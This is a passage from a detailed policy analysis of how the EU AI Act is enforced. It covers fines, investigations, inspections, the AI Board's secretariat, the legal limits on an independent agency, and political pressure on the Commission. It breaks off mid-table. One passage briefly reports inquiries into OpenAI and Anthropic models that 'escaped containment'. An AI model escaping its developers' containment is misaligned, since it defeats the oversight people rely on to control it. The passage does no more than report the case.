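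The developer can try to avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, for instance to block certain requests and report its test results every month. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can resolve an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the law. For models, the Commission can do this only with commitments to reduce a systemic risk.

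If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen a case it has closed. It may not be able to fine the developer for the broken commitment alone, because Article 101 does not list this as a ground. It would probably have to show that the developer had also broken a duty in the Act or refused a measure.

### The procedure for fining a model's developer

The Commission can fine the developer for breaking the Act, refusing information or access, giving misleading answers, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. In each case it must show intent or negligence.

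It first opens formal proceedings, which none of the powers described so far require. It then sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages plus evidence.

After receiving the findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the developer has named to the Commission may see the documents without redactions, and they must not share what they read. This protects competitors who have supplied evidence, but it means the developer's engineers, who may be best placed to notice a technical mistake, can't check everything. Even these outside experts can't see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

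If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by decision. It must first hear the German firm if the firm's complaint led to the proceedings. If the Commission imposes a fine, it informs the AI Board "as appropriate", and the developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. If the conduct ended in September 2026, the Commission would have until September 2031. A request for information in September 2029 would extend this to September 2034, and further steps could extend it to September 2036, plus any time in court. A developer gains little by dragging out a structured dialogue, because even the invitation to one restarts the period.

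### Investigating a system

Suppose the same developer also offers a chatbot that runs on its model. If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chatbot breaks the Act, it can open an investigation and must notify the company when it does. It can use its powers even before opening an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint from any person.

Article 75a gives the Office the powers that national authorities have under the EU's general law on market surveillance, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). These include ordering a product off the market, buying samples under a false name and reverse-engineering them. In April 2022, Benifei and Tudorache wanted the Commission to have similar powers. The Omnibus adds conditions to some of the Office's powers. Under its recitals, the Office may not avoid these conditions by using a related general power instead.

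The Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, its answer must be correct. The company must answer a decision, which has to mention the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice. The Office sends a copy of the request or decision to the national authority of the country where the company or its representative is based.

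The Office can order the company to give it access to the chatbot and explain how the chatbot works. Source code is harder to get than in a case about a model. The Office can get a high-risk system's code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests based on the company's documents have proved insufficient. The Office can also order the company to keep data and documents, which is worth doing early because a company may routinely delete the conversation records that would show what the chatbot told people.

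### On-site inspections and national judges

AI Office officials can enter the EU business premises of a company they are investigating. They can examine and copy records on any medium, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. The Office must notify the national authority beforehand, and it must tell the company the inspection's purpose and the possible fines. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if appropriate.

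Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask the Office to explain in detail why it suspects a breach and how serious the suspected breach is. The judge may not demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful.

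This division, which also exists in EU competition law, prevents 27 court systems from applying different standards to the same investigation. For the company, it means that the judge who can stop officials from entering has limited evidence, and the court with full powers of review usually rules long after the officials have left.

The Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it, and can appoint outside experts and auditors. It can use teams of national investigators if the authorities concerned agree. These options may help a small office that has never searched a company.

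The articles on models do not let the Commission inspect premises, so when it suspects a breach of the model rules alone, it has to rely on what the developer hands over and on its own tests. This limit matters less if the company also makes a chatbot. If officials searching its Dublin office for evidence about the chatbot found emails about concealed test results for the model, they could probably use the emails in a case about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, which covers both chatbots and models. But the Court of Justice could annul the inspection if the suspicion about the chatbot was a pretext.

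### Commitments, decisions and the right to be heard

In a case about a system, the AI Office can accept commitments from the company on any breach of the Act. If it considers them inadequate, it must reject them in a reasoned decision. It can reopen the case if the company breaks a commitment, if the facts change materially or if the company supplied false information. Unlike in cases about models, the Act expressly allows a fine for a broken commitment.

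If the case continues, the Office sends the company its preliminary findings and explains what measures it is considering. The company can see the file on terms it negotiates with the Office, and the Office sets the terms if they can't agree. The company also has the rights in *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), part of the general law on market surveillance. Under that article, the Office must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent. Article 94 extends these rights to developers of models.

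The final decision can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and impose a fine. The Office must publish decisions that establish a breach or make commitments binding, including the company's name and any penalty. The articles on models do not require publication. This is regrettable, because published decisions could show other developers what the Commission expects and let outsiders judge whether it had been too lenient.

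The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice, which has the same power to change fines as in cases about models. The Office can also recover from the company the full cost of its work on a breach.

### What the fines come to

The ceiling on fines for models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with €2 billion in turnover, the ceiling is €60 million. For one with €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies.

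Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for developers that refuse to provide information or access. Article 101 contains no such ceiling, and in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the single limit of 3% or €15 million also covers refusals. The lower figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities, which Article 75c extends to the AI Office in cases about systems. Even in those cases, refusing to obey a binding request can bring a fine of up to 3%.

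Article 99 sets the maximum fines for systems. For large companies, the maximum is the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is higher, and for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. Except for fines for prohibited practices, the Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and meet certain financial limits. The table gives the maximum fines for three companies.

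| Breach | €10 million turnover, 50 staff | €100 million turnover, 500 staff | €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: any breach, including refusing information or access | €15 million | €15 million | €60 million |
| System: prohibited practice | €700,000 | €35 million | €140 million |
| System: most other breaches, including refusing a binding request | €300,000 | €3 million | €60 million |
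| System: incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €100,000 | €1 million | €20 million |
| System: penalty for each day of delay | about €1,400 | about €13,700 | about €274,000 |

The lower maximum fines for small companies do not apply to models. Suppose a start-up with a turnover of €10 million trains its own language model and builds a tutoring app on it. It might face a maximum fine of €300,000 for a breach involving the app, but €15 million, one and a half times its annual turnover, for a breach involving the model. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would presumably never go that high, but the law does not guarantee the start-up a lower maximum.

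Daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover can force a company to answer a request, submit to an inspection, carry out an order or keep its commitments. The Act's wording is clumsy and could be misread as allowing 5% of annual turnover for every day, which would be €100 million a day for the largest company in the table. Under the more sensible reading, 5% of one day's turnover, that company would owe up to about €8.2 million after 30 days and €60 million after 219 days. The latter equals the maximum fine for most breaches.

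Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to impose one on a model's developer. The implementing regulation also mentions such payments in its rules on time limits, but the Commission cannot create a new penalty through an implementing regulation. If the developer refuses access to its model, the Commission can fine it up to €60 million, but the fine doesn't grow automatically with each week of refusal.

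Article 99 bases its percentages on the turnover of the "undertaking", which may mean the whole corporate group. Article 101 refers only to the turnover of the model's provider. A developer that belongs to a much larger group might therefore argue that only its own turnover counts under Article 101.

Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other EU laws set higher percentages. For the developer with €2 billion in turnover, the Digital Services Act's 6% would allow a fine of €120 million, and the GDPR's 4% would allow €80 million. Losing access to the European market may deter a developer more than any of these fines if its new model brings in hundreds of millions of euros.

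### Can the Office act within days?

Suppose criminals discover that a newly released model can break into hospital networks. The Commission could demand information with a very short deadline, since the Act sets no minimum. An evaluation would probably take too long, and the Office would have to consult the AI Board first. The Commission could instead ask the developer to restrict the model under Article 93. The developer would normally have 10 working days to comment, but in an emergency the Commission could act first and hear the developer afterwards.

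Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and on paper the Commission can order them within days.

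It is unclear whether this power would survive a legal challenge. Parliament and the Council put a similar power into the Digital Services Act itself, but the AI Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines. A developer could argue that a power to block its product falls under neither, and that only the legislators could have created it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation merely sets out how to do so quickly.

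The Commission has the better argument if it bases an emergency order on Article 93 as well. This would also make the order easier to enforce, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures. If the developer went to court, the order would stay in force unless the developer persuaded the judges to suspend it while the case was pending.

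The legal basis is stronger for systems. The Omnibus expressly gives the AI Office the ordinary power to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous product, and daily penalties can back up the order. The Office can act before national authorities reply to its notice. If the hospital attackers were using the developer's own chatbot, the Office might therefore do better to order the chatbot offline first. That order would not stop attackers who reached the same model through another company's product.

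A few days may still be too slow. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools for AI agents, software that pursues goals largely on its own. An agent can attack many targets in an afternoon, before anyone in Brussels knows. The implementing regulation allows for companies to share information in real time or nearly so, and lets the Commission define how and for how long. This might help officials notice a problem sooner, but they would still need staff to watch the data and someone with authority to decide at short notice.

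### Can it act before a release?

Article 92 of the AI Act does not expressly allow the Commission to evaluate models before release, and the Act's exclusion of development and testing may prevent it. Press coverage has suggested that the Commission does have this power, including Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The implementing regulation does allow the Commission to stop a model from reaching the market, which suggests that the regulation's drafters thought the Act covered some unreleased models. But an implementing regulation cannot extend the scope of the law it implements.

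The Commission would also need signs of an existing breach, and developers have few duties to breach before a release. The developer could have failed to notify the Commission that the model would cross the computing threshold. Or it could have skipped the required risk assessment, if the Commission is right that safety duties apply throughout a model's life. The Commission's position would be strongest if the developer had announced a European launch date and had no assessment to show. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) may eventually let the courts settle the question.

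The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer can notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold and release it the next day. The Act is stricter about some AI systems, mainly ones for biometric identification. When these need an outside assessment and fall under the AI Office, the Office must have an independent certification body check them before they go on sale. This requirement may apply to facial recognition products from December 2027.

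### What if the company leaves the EU?

The Act applies to anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a model there. The Commission can contact the developer through this representative, but the developer may have no assets in the EU from which to collect a fine.

Leaving the market does not cancel a fine for earlier breaches, and the time limits are the same as for a company that stays. National courts in the EU can enforce the Commission's fines against bank accounts, property and other assets there. Courts elsewhere generally do not collect another government's fines. A developer with no assets in the EU could therefore refuse to pay, but it could then never do business there again. If a fifth of its €2 billion turnover came from the EU, a €60 million fine would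 equal 15% of one year's EU sales, so most companies would probably pay the fine and stay in the market.

The Commission has less control over what a company does after it leaves the EU market. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the Act also covers systems and models whose output people use in the EU, but Article 2 states this rule only for systems. If a foreign company sells a hiring tool to an American firm that uses the results to choose staff in Spain, the Act can still apply to the tool. If a developer no longer offers a model in the EU, the Commission would need another connection to the EU, such as a European product that still runs on the model.

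Under the market surveillance law, if a system sold online poses a serious risk and nothing else works, an authority can also order the removal of online content about it or, failing that, make internet companies restrict access to the website. Article 75a gives the AI Office this power for the systems it oversees. People could still reach a blocked chatbot through a service that hides their location, and blocking the developer's website would not affect copies of a model that they had already downloaded.

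## The AI Office as secretariat to the AI Board and expert bodies

The AI Office is the AI Board's secretariat, and it must also consult the Board before evaluating a model. A secretariat calls meetings, drafts the agenda, prepares papers and keeps the minutes, but the members make the decisions. Most international bodies have one, usually without controversy. The AI Board's is unusual because the Board advises the Commission on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, and the Office does that enforcement for the Commission.

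### How the Board decides

Under Article 65 of the amended AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, each member state appoints one representative for three years, renewable once, and one of the representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office attends but cannot vote. Under its first rules of procedure, the Board aims for consensus (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024). If a member asks for a formal vote, a simple majority of members (14 of 27) is enough. Changing the rules takes two-thirds, or 18.

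The Board can give opinions on request or on its own initiative, for instance on draft guidelines, technical standards or the scientific panel's alerts. Its opinions do not bind the Commission but can influence it. In August 2025, the Commission published the Board's assessment of the code of practice for general-purpose models alongside its own. Both bodies found the code an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

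The chair of the AI Board has so far rotated every six months, from Hungary to Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland. Each of the last four had only two meetings to run, which is hardly enough to learn the subject, so the chair depends on the Office's full-time staff.

### What the Office does for the Board

Article 65(8) gives the Office the three tasks that the Spanish presidency proposed in 2023: the secretariat, convening meetings and preparing the agenda. The 2024 rules of procedure turned these into a larger job:

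- **Agenda:** the Office drafts it in consultation with the chair. If at least three countries give reasons for adding an item, the Office "should" add it. The Board adopts the agenda at the start of the meeting and can still change it then.
- **Papers:** the Office sends them out at least seven days before the meeting, or three in urgent cases.
- **Minutes:** the Office drafts them under the chair's responsibility.
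- **Sub-groups:** the Office proposes their terms of reference and chairs them, though the members may elect a co-chair.
- **Written votes:** the Office sends out the text and sets the deadline, which can be as short as five working days.

Chairing the Board's sub-groups is more than secretarial work, because they handle much of the Board's detailed work, for example on standards and medical devices, and their chair can influence what they report. Written votes also favour whoever drafted the text, because a country that doesn't reply counts as agreeing. The text passes unless at least 14 governments reply and withhold their agreement. However, a majority of members can stop a written vote and demand a meeting.

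### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

The Office also supports two expert bodies whose members the Commission appoints. One is the advisory forum, which includes companies, researchers and civil society groups. The EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights and three European standards organisations are permanent members. The forum first met in June 2026 and elected two co-chairs on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

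At that meeting the forum discussed AI companions and AI agents, two topics on which the Office wanted advice. Under the Act, the forum may prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The Act does not mention opinions on the forum's own initiative, as it does for the Board. The Office therefore has considerable influence over what the forum works on, although the forum must publish an annual report, which gives it one regular opportunity to raise other matters.

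The scientific panel's experts must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission appointed them in June 2026, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports. On 23 November the experts met in person for the first time and began planning work on five areas:

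- model evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- manipulation and related social risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

The panel mainly helps the Office enforce the law, so close contact between them is useful. The Board has more reason to keep its distance from the Office, because governments use it to comment on the Office's work. Governments may have to pay when their national authorities use the panel's experts.

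### Can a secretary steer a vote?

Critics of the arrangement can argue that whoever prepares a meeting shapes its result. The secretariat influences which topics come up, which options the papers present and how the draft conclusions read. Representatives who meet about four times a year and receive the papers a week beforehand will seldom rewrite them. The secretariat also has its own interest in the outcome, because if the Office handles an investigation badly, its own staff have to put that on the agenda, write the paper and record the criticism.

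For example, the Office might drop its inquiries into a developer after informal talks, even though several governments think it should have demanded access to the model. Three of them could ask for a discussion. But the Office would have the case file, and Article 66, which lists the Board's tasks, doesn't give the Board a right to see it, so the governments would have to rely largely on what the Office told them. This is a bigger problem than the agenda, and a different secretariat wouldn't solve it.

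The Board discussed the Commission's enforcement activities on 17 September 2026, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). This was less than seven weeks after the Office's powers over models took effect. Outsiders cannot easily tell how critical members are in such discussions. The Office's minutes of a March 2025 meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), do not name the "several" members who wanted more consultation and longer consultation periods. One member made suggestions about how detailed the minutes should be, and the Board agreed that governments wanting their position on record would have to say so when they spoke.

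### Austria's attempt to strengthen the chair

At the same meeting, one member, also unnamed, proposed a sub-group to review the rules of procedure, and the Board agreed by consensus. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* that, by October, Austria had proposed a major overhaul that could have reduced the Commission's influence in favour of an elected chair. The proposal would have clarified the Office's role, changed how the Board meets and decides, and redefined its relations with its working groups.

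The Board then seemed likely to reform itself in stages. *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it could elect its first chair as early as December 2025. But the governments did not agree in time, and Bertuzzi expected the rotating chair to continue until June 2026 (*EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, 2025). The rotation lasted longer than that, and Ireland was still chairing in November 2026.

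On 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect its chair for two years. The rules apply from the next meeting, expected in early March 2027, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). At the current pace of meetings, an elected chair would run about eight instead of two. The longer term should help the chair question the Office's drafts and follow up on earlier promises.

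It is only a partial success for Austria. The 2024 rules already required the Board to decide by January 2026 how it would choose its chair. The Commission's announcement mentions no change to the Office's own role. Article 65(8) assigns the agenda to the Office, and only Parliament and the Council can amend the Act, so new rules of procedure could not take that task away. The Office's right to chair sub-groups came from the 2024 rules, so the Board could end it on its own.

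### The case for sharing staff

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the Office has no vote and that the Board can amend the agenda and any text put before it. A separate secretariat would understand the subject less well unless it had its own lawyers and technical specialists, and such specialists are scarce. The Office's staff can also explain guidelines they wrote.

Sharing staff also spreads expertise. In March 2025 the Office's AI safety team briefed the Board on recent technical developments, and national representatives were keen to work more closely with the team. In November 2026 the forum and the Board discussed similar overviews of AI capabilities and incidents two days apart. Preparing such material once for both bodies saves time, but anything the Office overlooks will probably be missing from both discussions.

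Some evidence suggests that the Office has not abused its position. The proposal to review the rules could have reduced its influence, yet it appeared on the agenda and in the minutes. Bertuzzi attributes the later delay to disagreement among governments. The Office also has limited reason to manipulate a body whose opinions it can disregard. Still, disregarding a critical opinion damages the Office politically, and it avoids that damage if the Board never adopts one.

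### Two other ways to organise it

Parliament's 2023 text would have given the national authorities their own secretariat within an independent AI Office, whose management board they would have controlled. The authorities would also have sent the Office annual reports on serious incidents and prohibited practices, giving its staff information that did not come through the Commission.

This would largely have removed the conflict between the roles of secretary and enforcer, because Parliament's Office could not have fined companies. Full-time staff would still have had influence over part-time members, since an executive director who prepares every meeting can dominate a management board too.

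The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) instead gets its secretariat from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), under *Article 75* (2016) of the GDPR. The secretariat's staff work "exclusively under the instructions of the Chair" of the EDPB and have separate reporting lines from colleagues who do the EDPS's own work. This separation matters because the EDPS is itself a member of the EDPB, and because the secretariat, according to the EDPB, prepares and drafts opinions and binding decisions.

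| | AI Board | Parliament's 2023 text | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of the staff | Commission | Independent AI Office | EDPS |
| Who instructs them | Their superiors in the Commission | Executive director | The EDPB's chair |
| Employer's other work | Enforcing rules on models and some systems | Coordinating national authorities | Supervising EU institutions' use of personal data |
| What the members can decide | Advice | Advice and the running of the Office | Advice and binding decisions in disputes |

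The EDPB's independence has limits. It has legal personality, but its *Memorandum of Understanding* with the EDPS (2018) notes that it cannot legally take decisions on its budget, staff or financial administration. The chair can tell the staff what to do, but the EDPS formally decides how many there are. The staff also remain EDPS employees, and some may hope for their next job there.

In *Opinion 44/2023 on the Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the EDPS offered to extend this model to AI by providing the secretariat of Parliament's proposed AI Office. It argued that using an existing administration would save money and that its own independence would reassure everyone involved. It had an interest in the outcome, since the same opinion asked for more resources and a vote on the management board, but it had already done the same job for the EDPB for five years.

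The EDPB's arrangement looks like the better model for the AI Board. The AI Act does not give the Board legal personality, so it cannot simply hire a secretariat, and creating a new EU body for a handful of posts would be poor value. Parliament's solution makes sense only as part of a larger move to an independent agency. A small team inside the AI Office that took instructions only from the Board's chair would cost much less. An elected chair also makes this more practical, since staff would no longer answer to a new chair every six months.

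The Commission could agree to such a team now, because Article 65(8) specifies who provides the secretariat but not who instructs it. But a later Commission could withdraw from a voluntary agreement, so a lasting guarantee would have to be in the Act. The Board would also need a right to see enough of the Office's enforcement files to judge the Office's work, with protection for trade secrets. Otherwise, even an independent secretariat would have to write its papers from whatever the Office chose to share.

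## A Commission department or an independent agency

Having its own secretariat would give the AI Board some distance from the Commission, but the Commission would still decide every case about a model. Austria's objection that the AI Office is not independent of politics would remain. A regulator can be independent of companies, national governments or political leaders, and the Office is independent of each to a different degree.

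### Independent of whom?

The AI Office is fairly independent of companies. The EU budget pays for it, and developers of general-purpose models pay no supervisory fees, as Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) points out. No company can therefore threaten to withhold money. Members of the scientific panel may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

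The weak point is that the Office still learns much of what it knows about a model from the developer. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies urge Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. They also want the EU to stay vigilant in the face of "external pressures". None of the four recommendations listed in DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) is about which institution should enforce the AI Act. An agency that relied on developers' own test results would be no more independent of developers than the Office is.

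National governments have little direct control over the Office, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government and the AI Board can only advise. Governments have some indirect influence, since each nominates a commissioner and the Council shares control of the budget. An agency would often give them more influence, because national representatives sit on most agencies' boards. Under Parliament's 2023 text, a country with an AI company to protect would have had a vote on the board that ran the AI Office. Legislators can limit this influence, as they did at AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, where a chair and five independent full-time members decide on fines.

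The Office is least independent of the Commission's political leaders, meaning its president and the other commissioners. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note that DG CONNECT's management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. They found no provision in the Act or in the Decision of January 2024 setting out how much operational autonomy the Office has. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and to have adequate staff and money, but they found no equivalent guarantee of resources for the Office.

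In practice, officials probably settle most technical questions themselves. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls the Office a "quasi-agency" because it has some operational discretion but no legal independence. That discretion lasts only as long as the commissioners allow it, and they are most likely to take an interest in the biggest cases.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing if the commissioners departed from the Office's advice. The Office follows the Commission's rules on access to documents, which allow it to withhold documents to protect companies' commercial interests. Novelli and colleagues want a narrow reading of these exceptions and a public record of what the Office contributed to a decision. Such a record would help most where the commissioners did not follow the Office's advice.

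### Scrap iron, pensions and short selling

An agency with its own powers would have to respect limits that the Court of Justice began to set in the 1950s. Scrap iron was then scarce in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, and imported scrap cost more than local scrap. The Community's executive, the High Authority, made all steel companies share the extra cost. It let private bodies in Brussels run the scheme and set each company's contribution. Two Italian steel companies called Meroni did not pay, and the High Authority ordered them to. *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021), a study of the court files, found that the two companies complained that big Italian competitors dominated the scheme.

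In 1958 the Court annulled the orders. It held that an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can review against objective criteria. The Court also ruled out delegating powers the institution does not have itself, or discretion so wide that the recipient would in effect make economic policy. If this were the only judgment, an AI agency could check a developer's documents and run a prescribed test, but it could not decide how much risk of cyberattacks is acceptable in return for a useful model.

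The next limit came in the Court of Justice's *Romano v INAMI* (1981). Belgium's insurance institute had converted a migrant worker's Italian pension at an exchange rate prescribed by a committee of national officials, and a Brussels labour court asked whether that rule was valid. The Court answered that such a committee could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, reads this as limiting agencies to non-binding decisions. Under this rule, an AI agency could recommend a way of testing models for hacking skills but could not make developers use it.

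The Court relaxed both limits in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own in the hope that the price will fall. The United Kingdom challenged this power in court, arguing that it gave ESMA a large measure of political discretion. Advocate General Jääskinen, one of the Court's advisers, recommended annulling the power for a different reason. He thought it went beyond what a law harmonising the single market could contain (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013).

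The judges upheld the power because the law surrounded it with conditions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) sets out:

- ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had cross-border implications.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
- ESMA had to weigh the side effects on markets, consult the European Systemic Risk Board and notify the national authorities.
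- It had to review each measure at least every three months.

The Court also pointed out that the treaties now let people challenge agencies' acts in court, including acts that apply to everyone, which removed much of the reason for the rule in *Romano*. The treaties provide for the Commission to fill in the details of EU laws, but European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) concludes from the judgment that this is not a "closed system". Legislators may also let an agency make decisions that require special expertise.

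An AI agency on this pattern could order a developer to restrict a model if tests showed a serious cross-border threat. It would have to consult national authorities first, and the order would be subject to review every few months. The AI Act would have to spell out these conditions. The table shows how the judgments apply to the main powers an AI agency might want.

| Power | Under the judgments of 1958 and 1981 | Since 2014 |
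|---|---|---|
| Request documents and test models | Tests yes, binding requests doubtful | Yes |
| Make a testing method compulsory for all developers | No | Possible within criteria set by law |
| Fine a developer | Doubtful | Yes, if the law limits the agency's discretion |
| Restrict a model temporarily | No | Yes, under conditions like ESMA's |
| Decide what level of systemic risk is acceptable | No | Uncertain |
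| Change the threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act | No | No, the treaties reserve delegated acts for the Commission |

### How much discretion does AI enforcement involve?

The "uncertain" row is the most important. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, considers investigations, audits and tests technical, and thinks fines can be too if the law sets clear criteria. It sees more discretion in deciding whether a company has done enough about systemic risks. Yet it rates the AI Act's legal risk as low because the Act is mainly product regulation, in which the enforcer checks compliance. That reasoning is convincing for documentation, but less so for a model that might help attackers and is also useful to hospitals, because someone has to weigh the risk against the benefit.

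The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on a similar mixture of technical and political judgement. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, transferred Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Investors challenged the agency's decision, and the EU's General Court accepted that they could. On 18 June 2024 the Court of Justice disagreed. Simoncini explains that it found the technical and discretionary parts of the rescue "inextricably linked", so investors had to challenge the Commission's approval instead.

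The Single Resolution Board can, however, decide alone not to rescue a bank, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Board welcomed the ruling as confirming that it needs no endorsement from other institutions for such a decision.

By analogy, an AI agency could probably close a case or refuse to open one on its own authority. Withdrawing a leading model from the whole EU market would be legally safer with the Commission's endorsement, but that would bring politicians back into the cases where independence matters most. Legislators could avoid this by writing ESMA-style conditions into the Act, at the risk that a developer facing a large fine would ask the Court to rule that the agency should never have had the power.

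### Why enforcement by the Commission might bend

The case for taking that risk is an argument about incentives:

1. Enforcement should follow the evidence about a company's models and products.
2. The Commission also promotes investment in AI and negotiates trade with the countries where most large developers are based.
3. Companies and governments can threaten those other goals in order to influence a case.
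4. Commissioners responsible for all of these goals will therefore sometimes bend enforcement.

Few people would dispute the first premise, although an office with a small staff has to choose among cases and may reasonably start with the most dangerous. The second accurately describes the Commission's job. ChinaTechNews.com's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) describes the new enforcement team as part of a strategy for "tech sovereignty". In the week before enforcement began, that strategy included billions of euros in fines on large technology companies and record investment in European AI infrastructure.

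Political pressure could lead the Commission to spare an American company to avoid tariffs, or to punish one to help a European competitor. Bruegel warns of both, and adds that the AI Act's concept of "systemic risks" is still vague enough in practice for politicians to misuse. Pressure could also come from within the EU, for example from a French or German minister who wants the Office to go easy on a European developer.

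### What pressure has achieved so far

The Commission has made its clearest concessions when making rules. In July 2021 it suspended work on an EU digital levy, after pressure from the US and threats of tariffs on European countries with digital taxes of their own. In 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services, after the US threatened to exclude European companies from government contracts. Bruegel treats both decisions as yielding to trade threats, but there were other reasons too. Governments were negotiating a global tax deal in 2021, and several member states disliked the cloud requirements.

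The Commission's enforcement record is better. In spring 2025, while the US was raising tariffs, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. Both fines were far below the maximum of 10% of turnover. That might reflect caution towards the US, or simply that these were the first cases under a new law.

A competition case from September 2025 is the closest thing to a documented example of the Commission yielding to political pressure. The Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected because of talks on US car tariffs. The Commission announced a €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The delay did little harm, but it showed that a commissioner with no role in the investigation could delay the decision.

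The US then made its pressure more explicit by asking for concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, called this blackmail. The Commission still fined X in December 2025. Later that month the US barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

No comparable case exists yet under the AI Act. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules partly because of fears about competitiveness, but Parliament and the Council also had to approve the delay. Uuk relays a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". Virkkunen nonetheless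 said the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and the Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

The record shows strong pressure, concessions on legislation and at least one short delay in a case, but not that the Commission dropped a well-founded case. Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced its digital laws, but explains that distortion through inaction is hard to detect. If a tariff threat led the Office to quietly end its talks with a developer, outsiders would probably see only that the Office had taken no action.

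### Would an agency resist better?

Bruegel uses a simple game to argue that it would. Suppose that enforcing a rule against an American company is worth 2 to the EU and costs the US 1. A US tariff would cost the EU 5 and the US itself 3. (These numbers are illustrative. Bruegel assumes only that the EU gains more from enforcement than the US loses, and that a trade war would cost the EU more than it gains.)

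| | US imposes a tariff | US does not |
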